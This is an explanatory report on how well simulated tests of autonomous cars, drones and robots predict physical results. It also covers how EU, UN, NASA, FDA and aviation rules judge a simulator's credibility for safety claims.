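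*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) used synthetic images to calibrate sets of possible poses that should contain the true pose 90% of the time. On real photographs, the sets contained it 80.4% of the time in soft light and 66.0% in harsh light. Some failures were visible because the method returned no possible pose. But in 8% of the soft-light images and 18% of the harsh-light images, it returned a normal-looking set that left out the true pose.

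In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) found much lower figures with a deliberately simple pose estimator. Limits on its orientation error, also calibrated to hold for 90% of synthetic images, held for 21% to 38% of the soft-light photographs and 9% to 15% of the harsh-light ones.

Chenni and colleagues brought coverage back above the 90% target by making the synthetic calibration images look like the real photographs. A neural network changed the textures and lighting but kept the satellite's outline in place, so the original labels remained correct. The sets then contained the true pose about 93% of the time in both kinds of light, but they were much less precise. In two example images, the typical radius of the region around each of the satellite's reference points grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

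Even after the repair, coverage can fall short of its target by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of errors on the altered images and on real ones, and a team cannot measure that distance without labelled real images. The network also learned from unlabelled photographs taken in the same laboratory as the test images, an advantage that a real mission might not have.

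Robust conformal prediction adds a safety allowance for such differences. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes a method in which the team states the largest shift it expects between calibration and use, and the method sets a stricter limit to match. A team with too few real tests to measure the shift can only guess at this allowance, and the method cannot handle a large shift. In the case studies of *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), the actual shift was far larger than any valid setting allows, and coverage missed its 90% target in nearly all cases. Even new data from the original conditions differed from the calibration data by more than the method allowed.

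## How often do simulated results hold in physical tests?

There is no general rate at which simulated results hold in physical tests. In the matched tests described above, real and simulated distances between vehicles agreed almost perfectly, while a four-legged robot's real and simulated speed errors were almost unrelated. The answer also depends on what counts as agreement. It can mean that a real and a simulated car follow nearly the same path, that both pass or both fail, or only that two driving systems rank in the same order in simulation and in reality. Deployment decisions depend mainly on pass-or-fail results, but researchers compare those less often than images or paths.

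### One small car, four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) is one of the most detailed comparisons of simulated and physical tests. It used a small car on indoor tracks. A complete driving system controlled the car in 126 of the 311 test runs. The other 185 measured how the car moved and what its sensors registered.

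The team used four set-ups. In pure simulation, everything was virtual except the driving software. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drove around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software received the real car's sensor data with virtual obstacles added. In the real tests, the car, the sensor data and the obstacles were all real. Motion-capture cameras followed the real car so the simulator could keep a virtual copy in the same position.

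The tests used two driving systems. The camera system was a neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 images from real laps, that turned images directly into driving commands. The lidar system used separate programs to detect obstacles in depth measurements, plan a path and follow it. Each system drove an easy course, with both obstacles on straight stretches, and a hard course, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. Both systems also drove in a second room where the camera system had never been trained, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background.

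A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| System and course | Real driving | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
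| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation matched the physical tests only in the three rows where neither the real nor the simulated car failed. In the other three, every simulated failure was a false alarm, and the simulation missed every failure of the real car. The totals are close despite this, with failures in 7 of 29 runs for the real car and 5 of 29 for the simulated car.

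The mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as the real tests in every row. On the hard course, the lidar system also hit the same obstacle as in the real tests, although it left the lane at slightly different points. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests reproduced two of that system's four failures, but the car hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place, so an engineer investigating those two failures could have fixed the wrong problem.

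These failure rates are uncertain because there were few runs. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, and four failures in eight runs are compatible with a rate of about 16% to 84%. The exact match between mixed reality and real driving is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two failure rates are equal. The camera system's result on the hard course is stronger evidence of a difference between the real and simulated cars, because a split of five failures against none would occur less than 1% of the time if both were equally likely to fail.

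### Why the verdicts differed

The camera system was trained only on real images. On the hard course, it steered the real car past both obstacles every time, but with simulated images it left the lane in every run, whether the car was simulated or real. With mixed-reality images, which showed virtual obstacles in real scenes, it succeeded again. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the images using several measures, including the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Compared with real images of obstacles, the simulated images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

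In the new room, the same simulator overestimated how well the same network would drive. The real camera picked up backgrounds that the network had never encountered, and the network left the lane in all three runs. The simulated room probably didn't reproduce that change in background because its scenery was so plain. So a team could not have corrected the simulated results for this network by assuming that they were always worse than the real ones, or always better.

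The lidar system failed on the hard course because it detected obstacles too late. To check this, the team bypassed the detector and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. This is good evidence that detection was at fault, although chance alone would produce a difference of four failures in eight runs versus none in eight about 8% of the time. The result also shows that the simulation missed the problem because its depth data were too clean to cause the late detections that occurred in the real room.

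The team used the Fréchet distance to measure how far each path was from the real one. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither may turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect them the whole way. For the camera system on the hard course, it was 3.25 metres in pure simulation, 3.55 metres with the vehicle in the loop and 0.30 metres in mixed reality, on a track about four metres across. Part of the difference comes from the failed runs, because the leash must also connect the ends of the two paths, and a simulated run that stops halfway round the track ends far from a real run that finishes the lap.

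In separate tests, the team gave the real and simulated cars identical commands. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small to the left and 14% too small to the right. The real car steered unevenly, and the team suspects that the simulator's calibration relied on right turns. Over three seconds of straight driving, the simulated car went about 30% further than the real one. The team also reports a much lower average speed for the simulated car, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance, so one of those figures may be wrong.

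Putting a real car in the loop removed almost all of the error in turning radius and distance travelled, but it made braking distance, which matters most for the pedestrian, less accurate. The real car stopped in 18 centimetres. Pure simulation underestimated this by about 2 centimetres, and the vehicle-in-the-loop tests overestimated it by about 5 centimetres.

Differences in perception affected the test results more than these errors in motion did. With a real car in the loop, the camera system failed on the hard course as often as in pure simulation. With true obstacle positions, the lidar system's simulated path came within 0.25 metres of the real one, compared with 1.37 metres without them. Perception may not matter more for a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road, where stopping in time depends on friction.

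The experiment could not reveal some other kinds of error. The driving software ran on the same workstation in every set-up, so differences in processing time played no part. The lidar system took its position from the motion-capture cameras, which measured the distance between two markers to within half a millimetre, so localisation was close to perfect. The obstacles stood still, and the car moved at less than one metre per second in most tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic and may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

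Mixed reality also has its own errors, because the virtual obstacles did not always appear where real ones would have. The team measured the overlap between the outlines of matching real and virtual obstacles, dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. For a pair of obstacles, the overlap fell from 75% at a distance of 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres. Mixed reality also needs a real car in a real room, so it cannot run thousands of tests overnight. It is more suitable for checking scenarios that a simulator has already picked out. In this experiment, however, a team that rechecked only the simulated failures would have missed every real failure.

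### Earlier comparisons

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track with a full-size autonomous car. They described scenarios and safety requirements in a formal notation, which a program used to generate test cases in simulation. The team then selected some cases to run on the track, including both safe and unsafe ones from the simulation. They concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on a track, and that engineers can systematically evaluate the gap between simulation and track tests.

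Repeating both kinds of case makes it possible to calculate two transfer rates: the share of simulated failures that are also failures on the track, and the share of simulated passes that are also passes. A shortfall in the first rate consists of false alarms, and a shortfall in the second consists of false confidence. Suppose a team could repeat all of its 1,000 simulated scenarios on a track, with these invented results:

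| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 5 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 960 |

Here 75% of simulated failures and 98% of simulated passes hold on the track, and simulation and track agree in 97.5% of all scenarios. But the simulator missed 20 of the 35 real failures. Even a low error rate among simulated passes can account for most of the real failures, because there are so many more passes than failures. A team that repeated only the 20 simulated failures on the track would find none of the missed ones. If it also repeated randomly chosen passes, it would need about 49 of those tests for each missed failure it found.

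With the same method, the results for the small car were much worse. Only one of the six combinations of system and course produced failures in pure simulation, and none of those failures occurred in reality. The other five had no failures in simulation, but two of them had failures in reality.

Other researchers have compared simulators with each other, which is much cheaper than physical testing. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to find out how much the choice of simulator affects the results. Such a comparison sets a lower limit on simulation error without a physical test. If the same test passes in one simulator and fails in the other, at least one of them is wrong about the real car. If they disagree on 20% of tests, one of them must be wrong on at least 10%. The comparison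 sets no upper limit, because both simulators can be wrong in the same way.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) made use of such disagreements. It ran the same lane-keeping tests on two general-purpose simulators, which it calls "digital siblings", and prioritised failures that occurred in both. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. The paper checked these predictions against a digital twin, a virtual model built to match a particular physical object, in this case a small car. The result therefore shows that two simulators together can predict the results of a third, more specialised one.

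*Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested how well a digital twin of this kind represents its car by comparing a small physical car with its twin. According to Stocco, who led the work, the same lane-keeping network produced similar distributions of steering angles in the physical and simulated cars. But the two cars took different positions in the lane, and the network was less certain of its decisions in the real world. The positions can differ even when the steering angles are similar because small errors build up in a closed loop. A car whose heading is off by one degree drifts about 17 centimetres sideways in ten metres, so a difference that is hardly visible in a chart of steering angles can take a wheel over the line.

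The team also tested corrupted camera images and adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to mislead a network. Most but not all of the results transferred between the twin and the car. *Mind the Gap!* concludes that engineers can skip some physical tests, either because the outcome is the same in simulation and reality or because the network's uncertainty in simulation helps to predict the real outcome. But engineers have to run the physical tests at least once to learn which ones they can skip, and a new car or a retrained network may change the list.

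The earlier small-car studies had mostly shown that a gap existed, without isolating its causes. In the 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the simulated parts one at a time and traced the wrong verdicts to perception. Their results were also much less favourable than those of *Mind the Gap!*, probably in part because avoiding obstacles on a bend is harder than keeping to an empty lane. The two studies used different tasks and tests, so the difference in results doesn't show that simulators have become worse.

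Small cars do not reproduce many of the things that matter on a road, such as how a heavy car's suspension moves when it brakes. Stocco's group has since run tests on a full-size Volkswagen Passat, disturbing the inputs of one system that steers directly from camera images and one that uses lidar and a map. In his 2026 overview, Stocco lists oversteering, understeering, erratic starts, collisions and road departures among the failures, but does not say how often simulation had predicted them.

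### Drones and walking robots

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) started with the log of one real drone flight around a cargo container and used a search program to look for a simulated world that reproduced the flight. The program changed the size, position and angle of a virtual obstacle, flew the simulated drone around it, and kept the changes that brought the simulated path closer to the real one. Most comparisons instead start with a simulation and then repeat it on hardware.

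MazraehKhatiri ran the search ten times from each of two starting layouts. On average, it reduced the Fréchet distance between the paths from 6.87 to 1.14 metres for one layout and from 2.25 to 1.05 metres for the other. By another measure of distance, the remaining difference was about as large as the difference between repeated simulations of the same flight, which left little room for a closer match.

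But this was a fit to a known flight, which is easier than predicting a new one. Each run of the search ended with a different obstacle, and all of them produced realistic flights. One run moved the obstacle two metres, turned it by 30 degrees and made it 2.8 metres taller. A wrongly shaped obstacle can make up for errors in the simulated drone or the missing wind, much as a wrong delay can make up for the wrong friction in a braking test. Finding out whether the fitted simulation can predict new flights would require changing the mission, flying it in simulation and in reality, and comparing the results without further adjustment.

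The method's next step makes small changes to a scenario to find dangerous variants. The search started with a safe simulated flight past one large obstacle and placed a second obstacle where it made the drone fly erratically. The drone crashed in 25% of the simulated runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. No real drone repeated these flights, so the crash rate is an untested prediction.

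MazraehKhatiri then adapted the method for ANYbotics, a company that makes a four-legged inspection robot called ANYmal. The search generated 429 simulated tests designed to make an experimental navigation program fail. That program reached its goal in 40.3% of them, and an improved version did so in 71.2%. This comparison is biased towards the improved version because the tests targeted the experimental program's weaknesses. When the search generated 422 new tests against the improved version, it reached its goal in 68.3% of them. Comparing 68.3% with 40.3% gives better evidence that the improved version is more robust, at least in simulation, because each program faced tests aimed at its own weaknesses.

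ANYbotics kept the results for its commercial software confidential, so the evidence on real robots comes from a survey of eight engineers. They found the reality gap manageable for navigation but worried more about perception, because the simulator lacked sensor noise and its obstacles were too simple. One engineer had never seen a failure that the simulated tests had not already produced. However, physical tests of the company's released software had revealed two new types of failure, which the team then tried to reproduce in the simulator. The engineers' opinions are consistent with the results for the small car, but they do not show how many simulated failures also occurred on a real robot.

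### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

Developers of robot arms often use simulation to choose the best of several policies, which is less demanding than estimating a failure rate. Testing each policy on a real arm takes hours of supervised work. Recent work has extended this use of simulation to learned simulators. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Google's robot policies in a simulator based on Veo, the company's video-generating model.

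A simulator can rank policies correctly even if all its failure rates are wrong. Suppose a policy's simulated failure rate s is

s = r + b + e

where r is its real failure rate, b is an error that the simulator makes for every policy, and e is an error that affects only this one. The difference between two policies in simulation is then

s₁ − s₂ = (r₁ − r₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The shared error b cancels out. Running both policies on the same simulated scenarios also helps the comparison, because an unusually difficult set lowers both scores.

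Errors that grow with the failure rate do not change the order of the policies either. Suppose three policies really fail in 10%, 20% and 40% of attempts, and an optimistic world model turns half of the failures into successes. The simulated rates are then 5%, 10% and 20%, which are in the right order and have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. But if a customer accepts a failure rate of at most 6%, the policy that really fails in 10% of attempts will pass in simulation. When estimating a failure rate, errors shared by all policies matter as much as errors that differ between them, and lower rates require smaller errors. An error of one percentage point is minor if the true rate is 40%, but if the true rate is 1%, it can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

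Simulated rankings become unreliable when the policies' real failure rates are close. If the errors specific to each policy are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the simulator will misrank two policies about once in 400 comparisons when their real failure rates differ by 20 points, and about one time in three when they differ by 3 points. Successive versions of the same software may well be that close.

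Ranking systems by their simulated results also becomes unreliable when the simulator's errors affect them differently. On the small car's hard course, the camera system performed better in reality, but pure simulation reversed the order. The synthetic images worsened the camera system's results and the clean depth data improved the other's, so there was little shared error to cancel out. Mixed reality gave the right order. In the contest for small robot cars, a program known to work well on the real robots similarly scored badly in simulation.

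A simulator's errors probably affect two versions of one network with the same sensors more similarly than two systems with different sensors. If a simulator ranks versions of one policy correctly, that is therefore only weak evidence that it can rank different designs correctly.

Correlations between simulated and real scores depend on how varied the policies are. If a comparison includes an early policy that fails almost every time, nearly any simulator will rank it last, and the correlation will look high even if the order of the good policies is random. Small comparisons can also produce a correct ranking by chance. With only three policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the whole order right one time in six. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that any of the policies is safe enough, since they may all be dangerous.

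### What 235 studies measured

In the broadest survey of the evidence, Lambertenghi and colleagues started from 4,195 publications and kept 235 peer-reviewed studies, published since 2018, that measure the reality gap in testing automated driving or try to reduce it. Of these, 109 address the realism of scenarios and other road users, 105 address perception, and 62 address the behaviour of the test vehicle. Of those 62, 37 cover how the vehicle moves and 28 cover whether the whole system behaves realistically. Some studies belong to more than one group.

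A direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality appears in 132 studies (56%). "Matched" includes comparisons with recorded data, so a study can compare simulated lidar points with an old recording without driving a car. In 55 studies, the reference had real content for the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle, and 50 of these studies included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware.

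The survey sorts most of the measurements into four groups: sensor data and perception (107 studies), the driving system's behaviour or path (96), the vehicle's dynamics (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two groups, nine use at least three, and three use all four. The count for safety outcomes matters most for a safety case. About one study in seven reports any such outcome, and only eight report a pass/fail rate or a rate of disengagements, in which the automated system hands back control.

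These counts matter because an inaccurate simulation does not always produce a wrong verdict. The inaccuracy must first change what the driving system does, and that change must be large enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that each step needs its own evidence. More realistic images, for example, may not affect the driving, and even a study that measures both images and collisions has not necessarily shown that one caused the other.

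In the image-quality experiment that Stocco describes, measures that compare single images had at best a weak correlation with how well the driving networks performed. For several of them, a better score went with worse performance. The only measure to reach a moderate correlation covered a single type of object that mattered for the task, such as the lane markings for a lane-keeping network.

Tests with real components can mislead in the same way. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, using a real car corrected most of the errors in motion, but the camera system's result on the hard course was still wrong because it depended on the images. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that physical tests are evidence only for the aspects and conditions they compare. For instance, a comparison with recorded data is open-loop, so it cannot support a claim about closed-loop driving.

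These counts describe what researchers chose to study and publish, not how well simulation works. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that failed approaches and unpublished industrial practice are probably underrepresented. Developers may have far more matched tests than all the published studies put together. Outsiders can do little to combine the published results, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

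The survey recommends creating shared collections of paired tests that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts, as in the table of invented results above. It also recommends separating routine scenarios from those close to the boundary between a pass and a failure. Otherwise, easy tests can make almost any simulator look accurate. If 95% of scenarios are so easy that the car passes in both simulation and reality, and the simulator does no better than a coin toss on the rest, the verdicts will still agree 97.5% of the time.

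## When is a simulator credible enough to support a safety claim?

Credibility is justified trust that a simulator is good enough for a stated use, so it depends on the use as well as the simulator. A simulator that gives the right verdict in 97.5% of tests may be good enough for choosing scenarios to run on a track but far too inaccurate to show that a car hardly ever hits anyone. A buyer offered a "validated" simulator therefore still has to find out which uses it is valid for.

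Engineers in several industries have developed similar procedures for judging a simulator's credibility. The example below applies the European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), to a single claim, that the car stops for a crossing pedestrian on dry urban roads. The figures are invented.

### One claim, step by step

The team starts by writing down what the simulator must predict, which here is how far from the pedestrian the car stops at speeds of 20 to 50 km/h, on dry asphalt, in daylight, with adults crossing at walking pace. The team also considers what would happen if the predictions were wrong. A pedestrian could die, and few other tests would catch the mistake, since the team plans 50,000 simulated crossings and only 60 on a track. Under the EU rules, the possible harm and the influence of the simulated results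 determine how closely an assessor examines each model. The tyre and lidar models need a full assessment, while a model of the engine's sound needs none. In borderline cases the assessor decides.

The next step is verification, which checks that the program correctly implements the chosen equations. One method is to run a problem with a known answer. A car that brakes from 50 km/h with a constant friction coefficient of 0.9 and no delay should stop in 10.9 metres. If the simulator gives 12 metres, either the code or the settings are wrong. The EU rules also require the maker to search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.

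Even correct code makes numerical errors, because a simulator advances in small time steps. Suppose that in each step it moves the car at the speed the car had when the step began. It then ignores the slowing within the step and overestimates the braking distance by about

error = v Δt / 2

where v is the speed when braking starts and Δt is the length of a step. From 50 km/h, steps of 0.05 seconds give an error of about 35 centimetres, and steps of 0.01 seconds give about 7. The team can estimate this error without knowing the exact answer by halving the step. If the result changes by 17 centimetres, about 17 centimetres of error remain.

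The team then runs a sensitivity analysis, changing each parameter by a plausible amount to see which ones affect the result most. If the car normally stops in 12.3 metres, 10% less friction adds 1.2 metres and an extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1.4 metres. A car that is 10% heavier stops in almost the same distance, because the extra weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road. The team should therefore spend its time measuring friction and delay.

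Calibration adjusts the parameters until the simulation matches a set of measurements. Validation compares the calibrated simulator with reality, and it should use different measurements. Otherwise a wrong friction value can hide a wrong delay, as in the earlier example of errors that cancelled at 50 km/h but not at 80. The EU rules require the maker to document the calibration procedure and the validation data, but they do not expressly forbid using the same data for calibration and validation.

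Before the track tests, the team sets a tolerance, the largest difference between simulation and reality that it will accept. If it chose the tolerance afterwards, it could pick one to fit the results, such as 1.5 metres after seeing a worst error of 1.4. The right tolerance depends on the decision the results will support. Suppose a simulated crossing counts as a pass only if the car stops at least two metres short of the pedestrian. The team can then accept an error of one metre, because the real car would still stop in time. If any stop short of the pedestrian counted as a pass, the same error could hide a collision.

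The team runs its 60 track tests with a dummy, enters the measured speed, friction and delay of each test into the simulator, and finds that the simulated and real stopping positions agree to within one metre every time. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of such tests would miss the tolerance. The team should also compare the moment of detection, the moment the brakes engage and the speed during braking, because late detection and overly strong brakes in the simulator could together produce the right stopping position by accident. The EU regulation lists measures of this kind alongside the final outcome.

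Nobody will have measured the friction on a real street beforehand, so the team estimates how much each uncertain quantity varies and calculates how that variation affects the stopping distance.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Effect on stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.04 | 0.49 m |
| Braking delay | 0.03 seconds | 0.42 m |
| Simplifications in the models | | 0.30 m |
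| All three, if independent | | 0.71 m |

The last figure is the square root of the sum of the squares. Two metres is about 2.8 times that figure, so if the errors are normally distributed, a crossing that passes in simulation with exactly two metres to spare would end in a collision about once in 400 times. Reducing that to one in a million would take a margin of 3.4 metres, and the errors would have to stay normally distributed far out in the tail, which 60 tests cannot confirm. Some of the uncertainty is permanent because friction differs between streets. Better models could reduce the uncertainty that comes from simplification, and the EU rules require makers to try to separate the two kinds.

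Finally, the team declares the simulator's validity domain, the range of conditions over which it has shown the simulator to be accurate enough. Listing the range of each variable separately can overstate this domain, because the tests may include a fast car, a short pedestrian, a dark coat and a low sun without ever combining all four. If eight variables describe a pedestrian crossing, their extreme values can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, too many for 60 track tests to cover.

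The declaration also applies to a particular version of the simulator. The EU rules require makers to store every version that produces data for certification and to collect the evidence for its credibility in a "simulation handbook" that authorities can audit.

### What the EU rules require

Part 4 of the regulation's third annex names five properties that contribute to credibility:

- capability, or what the simulator can do and what risks come with it
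- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, or how much training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits the driving system and its ODD

The regulation sets no required level for any of them. The maker chooses the measures, sets the tolerance and has to justify it as acceptable for the purpose of the test. The approval authority assesses the maker's documents and can choose to run physical tests to check the complete toolchain (the set of connected simulation programs). It is not allowed to replace the maker's judgment of its simulation team's expertise with its own.

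This gives makers a lot of freedom. For example, they may validate individual models, combinations of models, the integrated system, or any selection of these. A maker that validated only the individual models could miss errors that matter only when the models are combined.

Physical tests provide a partial safeguard. The annex also bars approval based solely on computer simulations and requires the authority to conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests. Where pedestrians are part of the ODD, one test uses a dummy that crosses the lane at 5 km/h, sometimes with a distraction such as a ball or a shopping bag. A claim about crossing pedestrians must therefore always be backed by some real braking tests. But a few track tests can reliably expose only fairly common failures. A car that fails in one crossing out of 100 has about a 90% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

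*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the 2022 standard for judging a simulator's credibility unchanged. The amendment mostly concerns automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. It adds tests for these cars, which may drive at up to 30 km/h while parking, including one with a small obstacle just after a bend or on a ramp. The EU had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year, and the amendment prepares to lift that limit, starting with valet parking. An undetected error in a simulator could therefore soon affect far more cars.

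### The United Nations rules and the US position

The United Nations rules of June 2026 exist in two legal forms, one of which is a global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it on 24 June and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation does not bind carmakers directly. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, each party should start a process to bring all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and must give reasons if it decides that it cannot.

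The other form is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. They will adopt it automatically unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* summarises the draft global regulation's requirements for simulators. Makers have to document each toolchain's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft prescribes no level of fidelity, but it requires the simulation's quality to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and would benefit from strict requirements. A late amendment, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added a paragraph requiring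 makers to document every toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

The rules also govern how simulated results combine with other evidence. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence. This conclusion goes further than the paragraph, which counts real-world results toward the combined coverage.

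These requirements leave much to interpretation, so UN experts are writing a guidance document. It covers simulation credibility and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, creates no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. In a proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested that assessors could use virtual tests to confirm a maker's evidence, as long as the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Such tests could reveal a weakness in the car or a biased choice of scenarios. But if the assessor uses the maker's own simulator, any error in it will also affect the confirmation.

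The US delegation voted for the global regulation and welcomed it. Applying it in the United States is harder, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and federal safety standards must be objective enough for them to do so. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the industry, supported the regulation but called its requirements for simulation credibility "extremely prescriptive". It objected that they cover even the qualifications of individual staff but give no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. Both complaints fit the group's view that regulators should measure results and leave working methods to the companies.

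Regulators may soon apply similar rules to other vehicle technology. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to use the automated-driving text as the basis for general rules on virtual testing. They had not yet agreed on safety margins or levels of credibility.

### Spacecraft, medical devices and aircraft

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles. They estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, while Crater was based on tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated the damage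 in those tests. They had no evidence that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 640 times as large.

The first version of the standard, from 2008, rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the qualifications of the people involved. The decision-maker receives the ratings with the results. The EU's rules for cars cover many of the same factors but have no common scale.

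The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for medical device models, in 2018. Under this standard, the amount of evidence a model needs depends on how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, a model of a stent needs little evidence if engineers use it to choose which designs to test in a laboratory, and much more if it replaces the laboratory test. The US Food and Drug Administration built on this approach in its 2023 guidance. The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones, so it would not help a developer establish the credibility of a world model.

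In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator for a specific use, replacing animal trials of automatic insulin dosing systems. The simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, models people with type 1 diabetes. Developers still had to test their systems on people before selling them.

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for the flight simulators in which pilots train. The US rules list many manoeuvres, with a tolerance for each. For instance, when an aircraft needs more than 4,000 feet to brake to a stop, the simulated distance must be within 5% of the real one. These limits are practical because aircraft makers measure the same manoeuvres in flight tests and the simulators have one main use.

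### Should regulators set an accuracy threshold?

A single error threshold for driving simulators would be hard to choose because the acceptable error depends on how close the car comes to failing. The obvious measures of accuracy can also mislead. Image-quality scores, for example, did little to predict how well driving networks performed. London adds that a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, so toolchains are difficult to compare.

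A developer could meet an official error threshold by choosing easy tests or by tuning its simulator to the required ones. A team that has met the threshold may also stop looking for errors, even if its own safety claim requires a lower one.

On the other hand, makers have an incentive to set themselves a generous tolerance. An authority without a benchmark may struggle to reject a well-written justification, and two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. A conscientious maker can't be sure when it has finished the work, which is the industry group's complaint about the UN rules.

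Fixed limits make most sense for quantities that everyone measures the same way, such as braking distance on dry asphalt or the range at which a lidar detects a standard target. They would prevent poor simulators from being accepted because of a persuasive argument. For pedestrian behaviour or lidar in heavy rain, regulators don't yet have agreed tests like aviation's, so a common method for deriving the tolerance from the safety margin would be more useful than a fixed limit. London reports that a group at ASAM, an industry standards body, is working on standard measures of simulation quality.

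### How companies decide

Without a threshold, companies combine measurements with judgment. In interviews that Song and colleagues published in July 2026, one engineering manager compared results with requirements that the team had set before a test campaign. Others used measures of performance and scenario coverage to decide whether they needed more tests. Two interviewees relied partly on experience when it was unclear how much testing was enough, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

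To assess the whole vehicle, some companies look for saturation, when the car keeps behaving as expected as the mileage grows. One company releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. An interviewee from a small Japanese company described passing the official certification scenarios as a minimum and comparison with human drivers as a higher standard. None of this directly establishes that a simulator is accurate. A car can behave consistently for many miles without encountering a rare situation that the simulator models incorrectly.

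The interviewees knew of ways to add scenarios and improve realism, but they reported no established method for deciding when either was sufficient. They also had no generally effective way to argue that systems that learn from data are safe, and two of them named simulation fidelity as hard to justify. Companies rarely publish comparable results, so a team cannot easily check its standard against a competitor's.

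Nine interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts and relied on their accounts without inspecting the companies' tests. Still, the interviewees came from both large carmakers and smaller firms, and their answers suggest that the flexibility in the rules matches real uncertainty in the industry.

### The extrapolation problem

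Simulators are most valuable for events too dangerous to stage, but developers have the least data for validating simulations of those events. A European Commission regulation requires manufacturers to validate their simulation toolchains in enough scenarios to ensure that the toolchains work equally well in others. Tests in the chosen scenarios can make it more plausible that the toolchains work equally well elsewhere, but cannot establish it. The regulation also requires testers to avoid significant damage to the vehicle if they have other means of validation.

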